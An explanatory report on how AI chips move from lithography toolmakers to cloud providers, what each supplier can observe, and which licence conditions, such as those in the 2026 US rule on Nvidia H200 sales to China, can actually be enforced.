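# Which AI safety commitments can be enforced through conditions on chip supply

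## How AI chips reach their users and what each supplier can see

AI chips are processors that very quickly perform the multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Developers train a model by using a large body of data to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it performs well. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and only a few firms in a few countries can make chips good enough to do this.

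That concentration has led researchers and governments to consider supplying chips only to buyers who accept safety commitments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models of the day. The United States already sets more modest conditions, mostly on who may receive chips and how many. A supply condition is a promise that a buyer must keep, or a fact that must be true, for the buyer to receive chips, chipmaking equipment or service, or to go on receiving them. Chokepoint suppliers, the firms or countries whose product AI chips need and buyers cannot soon replace, have the best chance of imposing one. But a supplier can police only what it can find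 out, and most of the firms that help to make an AI chip learn very little about how it is used.

### From the lithography machine to the cloud account

The supply chain for an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100, which the Californian company launched in 2022 for data centres, begins with a machine from ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML sells these machines to chip factories and maintains them, so it knows where each one is and roughly how heavily the factory uses it.

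TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips. It is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips designed by other firms and sells none under its own name. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify international AI agreements, TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced logic, the part of a chip that calculates. Nvidia sends TSMC a design file, and TSMC returns finished wafers, which TSMC or another firm cuts into small rectangles of silicon called dies.

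An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. An H100 has five working stacks, so a memory maker that knows a customer's orders can estimate fairly well how many AI chips the customer plans to build. A packager then joins the logic and memory on a common base. TSMC also dominates this step, with a process called CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten found no current alternative to it at comparable scale or yield. Specialist packagers such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States handle many other chips.

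Many more firms become involved after the chips are packaged. Server makers, including Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro in the United States, build the chips into machines, commonly eight to a server. Nvidia often has no direct dealings with the final user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. The chips end up in a data centre, whose operator may use them itself or rent them out over the network. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run the largest rental businesses. Their customers, including many AI developers, may never physically handle a chip.

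| Supplier | Leading firms and countries | What it learns in the ordinary course of business | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), alone in EUV | Orders, factory addresses, service records | Which customers' chips the factory prints; anything about AI models |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) | Customer's name, design file, manufacturing process, number of wafers | Often the chip's true performance; the final user; the model |
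| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Number and type of stacks, buyer, delivery address | Where the finished chip goes; the model |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (US) | Full design and speed of the chip, direct buyers, software support requests | Buyers further down the chain, unless they ask for support; the model and its data |
| Packager | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | What the finished package contains, approximate transistor count, quantity | The final user; the model |
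| Server maker | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan), Dell, Supermicro (US) | Serial numbers, configuration, delivery address, warranty claims | Resale after delivery; the model |
| Distributor or reseller | Many firms in many countries | Its own buyer's name, payment and shipping address | Who stands behind that buyer; later movements; the model |
| Data centre operator | Cloud companies and specialist landlords, many countries | Number of machines, electricity use, cooling, tenants | What a tenant computes; its model, data and purpose |
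| Cloud provider | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US), and many smaller firms | Customer account, payments, chips rented and for how long, network traffic | Ordinarily the content of the customer's model, its training data and its purpose |

The pattern in the table arises because goods become more specific as they move down the chain, and so does what their sellers know. A lithography machine prints phone processors as well as AI chips, so its maker learns nothing about AI from selling one. A cloud account belongs to one customer, who uses particular chips on particular days. The number of sellers also rises down the chain, from one maker of EUV machines and three of high-bandwidth memory to many resellers and cloud firms. Belfield compared the upstream figures with those for nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that controls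 nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

So the firms that are hardest for a buyer to replace know the least about the buyer's AI work. Nvidia is a partial exception, because it has few serious rivals but is far enough down the supply chain to know its chips' exact speed and who many of its large customers are. Firms that occupy several places in the chain are another exception. Google designs AI chips, runs the data centres that hold them and trains its own models there, so it knows everything in the right-hand column of the table. But because Google is both supplier and user, a condition it set for itself would not bring in an outside observer.

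Outsiders can trace many AI chips to their owners through public records. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which was limited to large sites, covered only 15% of them. Sellers' invoices don't track chips past the first resale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that neither exporters nor US officials had a reliable way to know who held AI chips after export, or how the holders used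 them. In one case it describes, a smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia to order 2,400 chips from a reseller, whose paperwork would have shown a genuine address. The smuggler installed the chips in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China.

### The TSMC dies inside Huawei's processors

The best-documented case of a supplier failing to see where its chips ended up involves Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Huawei has been on the US Entity List since May 2019, so firms may not send it US-controlled goods without special permission. In 2020 the United States extended the restriction to chips that foreign firms such as TSMC make with US technology. Huawei sells its own AI processors under the name Ascend. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened an Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made.

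The die matched one that TSMC had manufactured for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to sources in a Reuters story carried by The Japan Times (2025). TSMC had not knowingly sold the die to Huawei, and Sophgo has denied any business with Huawei. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to the matching design and that they had likely ended up with Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and, in October 2024, notified the US and Taiwanese authorities.

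TSMC knew who had placed this order, what the layout looked like, which process it used and how many wafers left the factory, but it could not tell from this whose processor the die would go into. Someone examining a finished product in a laboratory found out only after production had reached the millions.

TSMC was blunter about its position afterwards. Its annual report for 2024 told shareholders that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into the use and users of final products. The Taipei Times (2025) interpreted this as a statement of how hard it is for TSMC to make its customers comply with export controls. The report for 2025 repeats the point and adds that export controls often depend on a chip's features or performance, which foundries "may not be able to verify independently". It also names customers as possible diverters, where the previous year's report referred to "business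 partners". These statements are not neutral evidence, because a company facing a possible fine has good reason to stress what it could not have known. But TSMC does have a lot to check, since it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explained why that test was too weak. Chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and have a separate packager build it into a chip that exceeds it. Even when the foundry does the packaging, its contract may forbid it to analyse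 the customer's design file, which is a poor guide to performance anyway.

BIS therefore based its 2025 rule on facts that a foundry can check. A foundry knows its own manufacturing process and can get the transistor count from the packager. Under the rule, the foundry must presume that a logic chip made on a sufficiently advanced process is a restricted AI chip unless an exception applies. For example, a trusted designer may vouch for the chip (BIS initially named 33, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet), or a trusted packager may attest to its transistor count (BIS named 24). For designers that qualify without being on the list, the foundry must send BIS quarterly reports with the designer's name, the products, the quantities sold and a completed vetting form.

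In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways around the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), foundries can no longer rely on the specifications a customer gives them, and TSMC has reportedly held back some orders as a result. The affected processes, at 16 and 14 nanometres, are about a decade old and also serve phones, televisions and cars. A foundry can measure the process and the transistor count, but rules based on these catch many chips that have nothing to do with AI. Even with perfect compliance, a foundry would know that a die belonged in an AI processor and which firm had ordered it, but not how the chip was used or anything about the model it ran.

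### Measuring computing power

Any condition about quantity needs a unit, and three are in common use.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The total number of FLOP that went into training measures the size of a training run. Belfield gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in 2023, a ten-thousandfold increase. Regulators have used 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for extra scrutiny. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar, measures speed.)

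US export rules measure chip speed by total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits that represent each number. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps designers from making a chip look slower or faster by quoting its speed at a convenient precision.

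Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. A chip with half the H100's speed counts as half. Peak speed doesn't account for everything that affects performance, notably memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of roughly 2,400, about 15% of an H100's, but it moves data to and from memory faster, which matters a good deal for running trained models.

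The units can be converted into one another with some care. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for the computing power that a data centre may provide to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries before its chips need a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. At 15,800 TPP per H100, the threshold is about 760 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. Ten thousand H100s running at peak speed would perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4 in a little over three weeks. A real training run would take perhaps two or three times as long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

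These measures matter for enforcement because different suppliers can count them. A chip's designer knows its TPP before the first sale. Sellers can total a stock of H100-equivalents, but only from the deliveries they invoiced. The FLOP in a training run are performed inside a data centre after all the hardware has been delivered. A cloud provider can calculate an upper bound on them from the chips a customer rented and the hours they ran, but it cannot tell from the bill whether the customer trained one large model or forty small ones.

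### Licences and contracts

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled good abroad, normally to a named recipient and often for a stated use. BIS issues the US licences for AI chips, including many for chips made entirely abroad, because US law also covers foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have their own licensing authorities. National rules differ, so a shipment could breach US law without breaking any criminal law in the place it left. *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Taiwan still did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, though its government was considering curbs.

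A government can attach conditions when it grants a licence. The US rule in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of certain AI chips to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers, and it requires the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. A seller could write similar terms into a sales contract without any government involvement, but licences and contracts differ in who can act on a breach and what they can do about it.

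A contract binds only the parties who signed it, so if the buyer resells the chips, the new owner is not bound. The seller may sue the buyer for damages or refuse further orders, but only if it discovers the breach and is willing to lose the customer. A licence condition is backed by public law, so officials can demand records, bring criminal charges and impose fines. Controls can also still apply after the goods change hands. Under the November 2026 rule, a licence may be necessary for a later change of use even if the holder took no part in the original export. The maximum fine is twice the value of the unauthorised transaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, and for TSMC the sum under discussion in April 2025 was $1 billion or more. Actual fines can be well below the maximum. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate paid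 $300 million over drives worth $1.1 billion that it had sent to Huawei, a little over a quarter of their value.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, illustrates a supplier's power to refuse sales and a government's power to investigate. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reports that Commerce opened the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, which it could do without going to court or proving anything. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive. The government could compel records and question people, though abroad it worked alongside the local authorities, and its criminal investigation was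 still open in November 2026.

A government's condition is not always more durable than a private seller's, because a government can drop its condition whenever its policy changes, while a seller cannot change a signed contract without the buyer's agreement. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. By May a new administration had announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

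## What makes a condition enforceable, tested on the licence terms for Nvidia's H200

Whether a condition is legally binding, meaning that someone may lawfully punish a breach, is separate from whether anyone can enforce it. For about eighteen months before BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, an exporter who ignored it was breaking the law but faced little risk of punishment. Conversely, no law obliged Nvidia to put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, but losing access to Nvidia's chips is a serious penalty for any company that depends on them.

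### Four tests

An enforceable condition passes four tests:

1. A breach leaves a trace that the supplier can obtain.
2. The trace points to the buyer.
3. The supplier can withdraw something the buyer needs, soon enough to matter.
4. The supplier would in fact withdraw it, even at some cost to itself.

The supplier may be the firm that sells the chips or the government that licenses the sale. If a condition fails any of the tests, compliance depends on the buyer's goodwill.

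The Sophgo case failed only the third test. A laboratory found the die, its design led back to Sophgo's order, and TSMC stopped shipping, but it could not take back the dies it had already delivered.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much one weak link matters. Suppose a buyer would gain G by breaking a condition and would lose L if the supplier cut it off. Let d be the probability that the supplier detects the breach, a the probability that it can then attribute the breach to the buyer, and w the probability that it would then act. A buyer who cares only about its own gains will keep the condition if

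d × a × w × L > G.

With d = 0.5, a = 0.8 and w = 0.5, the probabilities multiply to 0.2, so the buyer's loss from being cut off must be more than five times its gain from the breach. If the chance of detection falls to 5%, the loss must be more than fifty times the gain. The third test is about L, which shrinks as the buyer accumulates chips or finds another source. These numbers are invented, and real buyers also worry about their reputations. Still, the inequality shows that detection need not be certain. A buyer that depends on steady deliveries may keep a promise even if the supplier can check it only occasionally.

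Conditions that the buyer must meet before shipment are much easier to enforce than conditions that must hold for years afterwards. Before shipment, the buyer has to provide evidence that it has met the condition, and the supplier can keep the chips if the evidence is poor. After shipment, the supplier has to find any breach itself, and it can withhold only what the buyer still wants, such as more chips, spare parts or software support. Many conditions combine both kinds. For example, a buyer may have to submit a security plan before delivery and follow it afterwards, and it could submit an excellent plan and then ignore it.

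### The terms of the January 2026 rule

The US rule on selling Nvidia's H200 to China puts both kinds of condition into one licence application. The H200 is a version of the H100 with the same processing speed but larger, faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to review applications to send it to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that sales would be allowed, and the following month BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into regulation.

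Under the new policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both fall within these limits. The exporter must certify a list of facts and promises, but a complete certification doesn't entitle it to a licence. If an application includes neither the certification nor a commitment to supply it before export, BIS returns to a presumption of denial. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, said in its press release that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

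Several of the licence terms have the form that a safety commitment would take, in that the buyer gets chips in return for a promise about who will use them and how. This makes the terms a good way to try out the four tests, even though none requires a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to limit the size of a training run.

Three of the terms concern the exporter's own business. Its shipments to China must not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. They must not delay any American order for advanced chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment before it leaves for China.

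The other terms concern the Chinese recipient. The chips may not be used for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes, and military and blacklisted users may not access them remotely. The recipient must describe its physical security and its customer screening ("know your customer", or KYC). The exporter must also obtain a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have their parent company in, China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the recipient rents out the chips, it may not pass the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give military or blacklisted users remote access to such a model.

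The table applies the four tests to each term. For the exporter's own promises, the second test is whether the trace points to the exporter.

| Term | 1. Does a breach leave a trace? | 2. Does it point to the right party? | 3. What can the US withdraw in time? | 4. Would it? | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume ratio | Yes, in sales records, though end use in the US is harder to confirm | Yes, the exporter | The next licence | Uncertain, since BIS can change the ratio | Yes, if BIS wants to |
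| US laboratory testing | Yes, a missing or failed certificate | Yes, the exporter | The shipment itself | Likely, since testing also brings in a tariff | Yes |
| No harm to US supply | Sometimes, if a delayed customer complains | Seldom, since orders run late for many reasons | The next licence | Uncertain | Barely |
| No military or intelligence use | Rarely | Often not, since a military user can rent through another company | Only future chips and support | Uncertain | No |
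| Customer screening | Missing plan: yes. Lax practice: rarely | Yes, if a barred customer comes to light | Before delivery, the chips; afterwards, only future supply | Likely for the plan, uncertain for the practice | The plan, but not the practice |
| List of remote users | Missing list: yes. Unlisted user: only through a leak or intelligence work | Yes, if the user's chips can be identified | As for screening | As for screening | The list, but seldom its accuracy |
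| Limits on transferring weights | Almost never, since the transfer is a copied file | Rarely, since weights carry no record of the chips that trained them | Only future chips and support | Uncertain | No |
| Physical security | Missing plan: yes. Lax practice: only through a visit or missing chips | Yes | As for screening | As for screening | The plan; the practice only with inspections |

All eight terms have the same legal standing, but they differ greatly in how well they can be enforced. The laboratory testing requirement is the most enforceable. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the sale, must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications. It can test a sample it chooses instead of every chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and all exporters using that laboratory then lose case-by-case review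 until they name another.

The government also has a financial reason to insist on the testing. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so testing them in the United States means importing them. A presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on those imports the day after BIS issued the rule. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) noted that taxing the chips as imports might be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that the tariff would raise $6.75 billion at most.

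But the laboratory confirms only that the chip is no more powerful than Nvidia declared. The buyer could break all its promises without affecting the result.

### Does the ratio count chips or processing power?

The rule's binding paragraph sets the volume ratio in TPP. For a given chip, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may be no more than half of the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there, counting from the chip's launch to the date of the application. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, Chris McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, instead describes a cap on the number of chips, and the rule's introduction refers to the amount of "product" shipped.

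The two methods give the same answer for a single chip model. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s and assumed that 85% of them, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. At a TPP of 15,800 each, those chips total about 26.9 billion TPP. Half of that is 13.4 billion, or 850,000 H200s, which is also half the number of chips.

The methods would give different results if an exporter could pool chips of different speeds, or sell China a slower version and count it against American sales of the original. The second looks hard to do, because the paragraph identifies the chip by its TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications, and the exporter must explain any change in them since launch. A slower version would presumably count as a different product with few or no American sales, so its allowance would be tiny.

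The phrase "end use in the United States" is a more practical weakness, because an American invoice doesn't prove that a chip stayed in America after resale. CNAS had to infer the 85% from the American share of the world's AI supercomputers. A higher US figure would give Nvidia a bigger allowance, so BIS has reason to scrutinize how Nvidia calculates it.

The estimates of the allowance are nevertheless fairly close. CNAS reached about 890,000 H200-equivalents (units of one H200's computing power) by including AMD's MI325X. McGuire reached around a million H200s, plus perhaps another million H100s, by treating all two million as American sales. IAPS put the initial limit at 900,000 and expected it to rise by 150,000 a quarter for a while, whereas CNAS expected little growth because American buyers had moved on to newer chips. BIS can compare whichever figure is right with export records, but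 it can't check most of the other terms this way.

### What the Commerce Department could prove

McGuire called the rule unenforceable because it relies on certifications that Commerce could hardly ever prove to be knowingly false.

His first example is the certification about American supply. High-bandwidth memory was so scarce that chips made for China would almost inevitably use memory that chips for American customers needed. CNAS made the same point with figures. TSMC's chief executive had said that advanced manufacturing capacity was about three times short of demand, and SK Hynix, with roughly 60% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, had sold out through 2026. The certification is probably false in general, but to show that a particular Chinese order delayed a particular American one, BIS would need the order books of several companies. IAPS saw one possible source of evidence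 in complaints from American customers whose orders ran late. Foundries have no comparable reason to report how they divided their capacity.

McGuire's other example is customer screening. The most likely buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which he described as having documented relationships with China's military and security services. The US Department of Defense lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". An exporter would therefore have to certify that such firms would reliably prevent the military from using their machines. CNAS added that Chinese law requires companies to assist the military, so a cloud provider could not be expected to refuse or report a customer that the state wanted it to serve. Even honest screening would miss some customers with military ties. CNAS cited research from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology which found that nearly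 three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms reporting no state ownership.

McGuire concluded that the rule would block most or all exports if BIS applied it faithfully, and would address none of the original concerns if BIS applied it loosely. The first half is more favourable to the rule than his title, which calls it unenforceable. Commerce has to prove that a certification was knowingly false to punish an exporter, but it can refuse a licence merely because it is unconvinced. BIS could therefore have refused any application by finding the evidence about memory supply inadequate. CNAS argued along similar lines that exporters should bear a heavy burden of proof. McGuire's objection about proof is much stronger against promises the buyer has to keep after delivery, because by then the chips have gone and the burden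 is on the government.

IAPS focused on those later promises. It considered the requirements themselves sound but thought BIS had almost no leverage over chips already in China. An H200 has no "kill switch", and the threat to refuse future sales is weak if a buyer can get hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction, since it may not need more. In the inequality above, L is very small for a buyer that takes its whole allowance at once.

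That argument depends on the size of the deliveries. A buyer that receives its chips in instalments can lose the remaining deliveries if it breaks a condition, and US officials considered a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Smaller deliveries would not have helped BIS detect violations. BIS promised in the rule to "routinely confirm" the certifications by any methods it considered appropriate, but the rule doesn't give its staff access to a Chinese company's network. IAPS, which repeated a description of BIS enforcement as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel", doubted that BIS would notice someone copying model weights or renting chips to a barred customer.

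The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also judged the H200 requirements difficult to audit and enforce after export. McGuire, CNAS and IAPS all criticised the sales themselves, so they had a reason to stress the rule's weaknesses. But it is hard to find a mistake in what they say about what happens after delivery.

### The case for certifications anyway

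ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's note to clients, warned of "certification risk" in its title. The risk is that whoever signs a certification can be liable if it turns out to be false. The signatory here is normally an American company with assets that American courts can reach, so it is much easier to pursue than a buyer in China.

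AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. If a false certification made all of those sales unauthorised, the maximum fine, at twice their value, would be $4.8 billion. Even a small chance of such a fine might persuade an exporter to question its customers more carefully.

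Certifications also force companies to disclose information BIS might otherwise never learn, such as the names of the customers a Chinese cloud company intends to serve. If a leak or an intelligence report later shows an unlisted company using the chips, that alone is evidence of a breach. BIS wouldn't have to show what the company was using them for, which is usually far harder to find out. Similarly, if an inspector were ever allowed into the building, they could check its security against the plan the company submitted.

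This reply works well for the exporter's own statements but less well for the buyer's promises. A Chinese company might describe a strict screening procedure to Nvidia, which reasonably believes the description and passes it on. If the company later abandons the procedure, American law can still reach Nvidia, but Nvidia has not lied. The company at fault would be in China with the chips, beyond that law's reach.

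Nvidia's conduct suggests that the licence terms had practical force. *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard in February 2026, reported that the US government was ready to approve sales to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but Nvidia had not accepted some of the conditions, including the customer-screening (KYC) requirement as drafted. Nvidia would presumably have accepted them if it thought it could break them without consequence. Nvidia disputed this account, saying that "KYC is not the issue" and that conditions had to be "commercially practical", or customers would turn to foreign alternatives. It also said it was an intermediary that could not accept or reject conditions on its own, since its customers would have to comply with them.

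A former Commerce official told Reuters how licence conditions are negotiated. Commerce circulates a pending licence with proposed conditions to the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Once they agree, it may send the conditions to the applicant, who can suggest changes, which then go back to the departments. The applicant therefore has a say in the wording of the terms that will bind it, and it has most influence when the government wants the sale to happen. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a congressional hearing that month that Nvidia "must live with" the terms. But when asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the restrictions, he deferred to the president, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

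### What happened to the H200s

For most of 2026 the Chinese government did the most to keep H200s out of China. CNAS reported in mid-January that Chinese customs had told agents the chips could not enter the country, and that officials had told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". By early February Beijing had given preliminary approval to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, but the details were unsettled. In April Lutnick told a Senate hearing that Nvidia had still sold none, because Beijing wanted companies to keep their investment focused on domestic industry (The Standard, *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*).

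Meanwhile, BIS cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". The total is close to the limit of 890,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS had calculated, though the match may be partly luck, since the two figures use slightly different units and CNAS's is only an estimate. If CNAS was about right, BIS had approved nearly the whole allowance within six months, when hardly any chips had been delivered and nobody could have learned how the buyers would behave.

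Deliveries began in the summer. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips under import licences that China granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

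By early November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and that small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. IAPS's tariff estimate implies a price of around $30,000 per chip, so $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the 600,000 as sales to China, or they had reached Hong Kong some other way.

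US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips left the United States under licence, the export that the licence controlled had already happened. BIS could still pursue an unlawful transfer, but it could no longer keep the chips in the United States. The supplier has the most leverage before export, and that point had passed before most of the buyers had received any chips.

Beijing's policy also complicates the third test, which assumes that the buyer needs what the supplier can withdraw. Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than six million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. But their government was willing to go without most of the chips to depend less on American technology. A threat to stop supply might therefore worry ByteDance a good deal but have little effect on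 Beijing, and if the two disagree about a condition, ByteDance has to obey Beijing.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Two days later BIS's new rule on remote access took effect. Morrison Foerster lists four main changes in the rule, none of which alters the January terms. The promises that buyers must keep after delivery have had very little testing, because modest numbers of chips have been in use for only a few months.

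There is more evidence on whether officials would act against a breach, and it is not encouraging. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. Axios's *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that Lutnick had stalled curbs on chip sales that Trump had approved three times. When the remote-access rule did come out, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. BIS would have to enforce the H200 terms,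 but other parts of the government were apparently pressing harder for control.

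## What a supplier can withdraw

If a Chinese company breaks the H200 terms, almost the only penalty US officials can impose is to refuse further sales. Suppliers of some other products have more options, and engineers have proposed ways to give chip suppliers more options too. The options differ mainly in how long the buyer can carry on as before, and the table lists them from the slowest to take effect to the fastest.

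| What the supplier withdraws | Who could do it | How soon the buyer feels it | Partial or reversible? | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future chips or machines | Chip designer, foundry, toolmaker, licensing government | From the next planned delivery, with a loss that grows over years | Both | Yes |
| Maintenance, parts, software updates | Toolmaker or chip designer, or its government | Up to about a year for chipmaking tools; slowly for AI chips | Both, though a neglected tool may never restart | Yes |
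| Renewal of an expiring chip licence | Whoever holds the signing key | When the current licence runs out, days to months later | Both, chip by chip | No, only designs |
| The working of installed hardware | Whoever controls a remote shut-off | At once | Machine by machine; no public information on reversing it | Reportedly for ASML's EUV machines; Nvidia denies it for its chips |

### Refusing chips and ending service

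Refusing to supply future chips takes the least preparation, as Nvidia showed with Megaspeed. A supplier can also refuse in part, by reducing an order, delaying it or offering an older model, and it can later reverse its decision. Belfield's proposed agreement depends on such reversals, since participating states would reassess a country they had cut off once it complied with the safeguards. But the buyer keeps every chip it has already received.

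A supplier can affect equipment that a buyer already owns by ending service, provided the equipment needs constant attention, as chipmaking tools do. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker TEL keep full-time staff at chip factories to swap parts and recalibrate machines, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, and some experts think China's advanced tools would all be inoperable within a year without that staff. ASML's EUV machines, which it is not allowed to sell to China, may fail sooner. People quoted in a 2024 Bloomberg story in the Bangkok Post, *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Some customers have joint service contracts and do part of the routine maintenance themselves, which would presumably keep their machines running a little longer.

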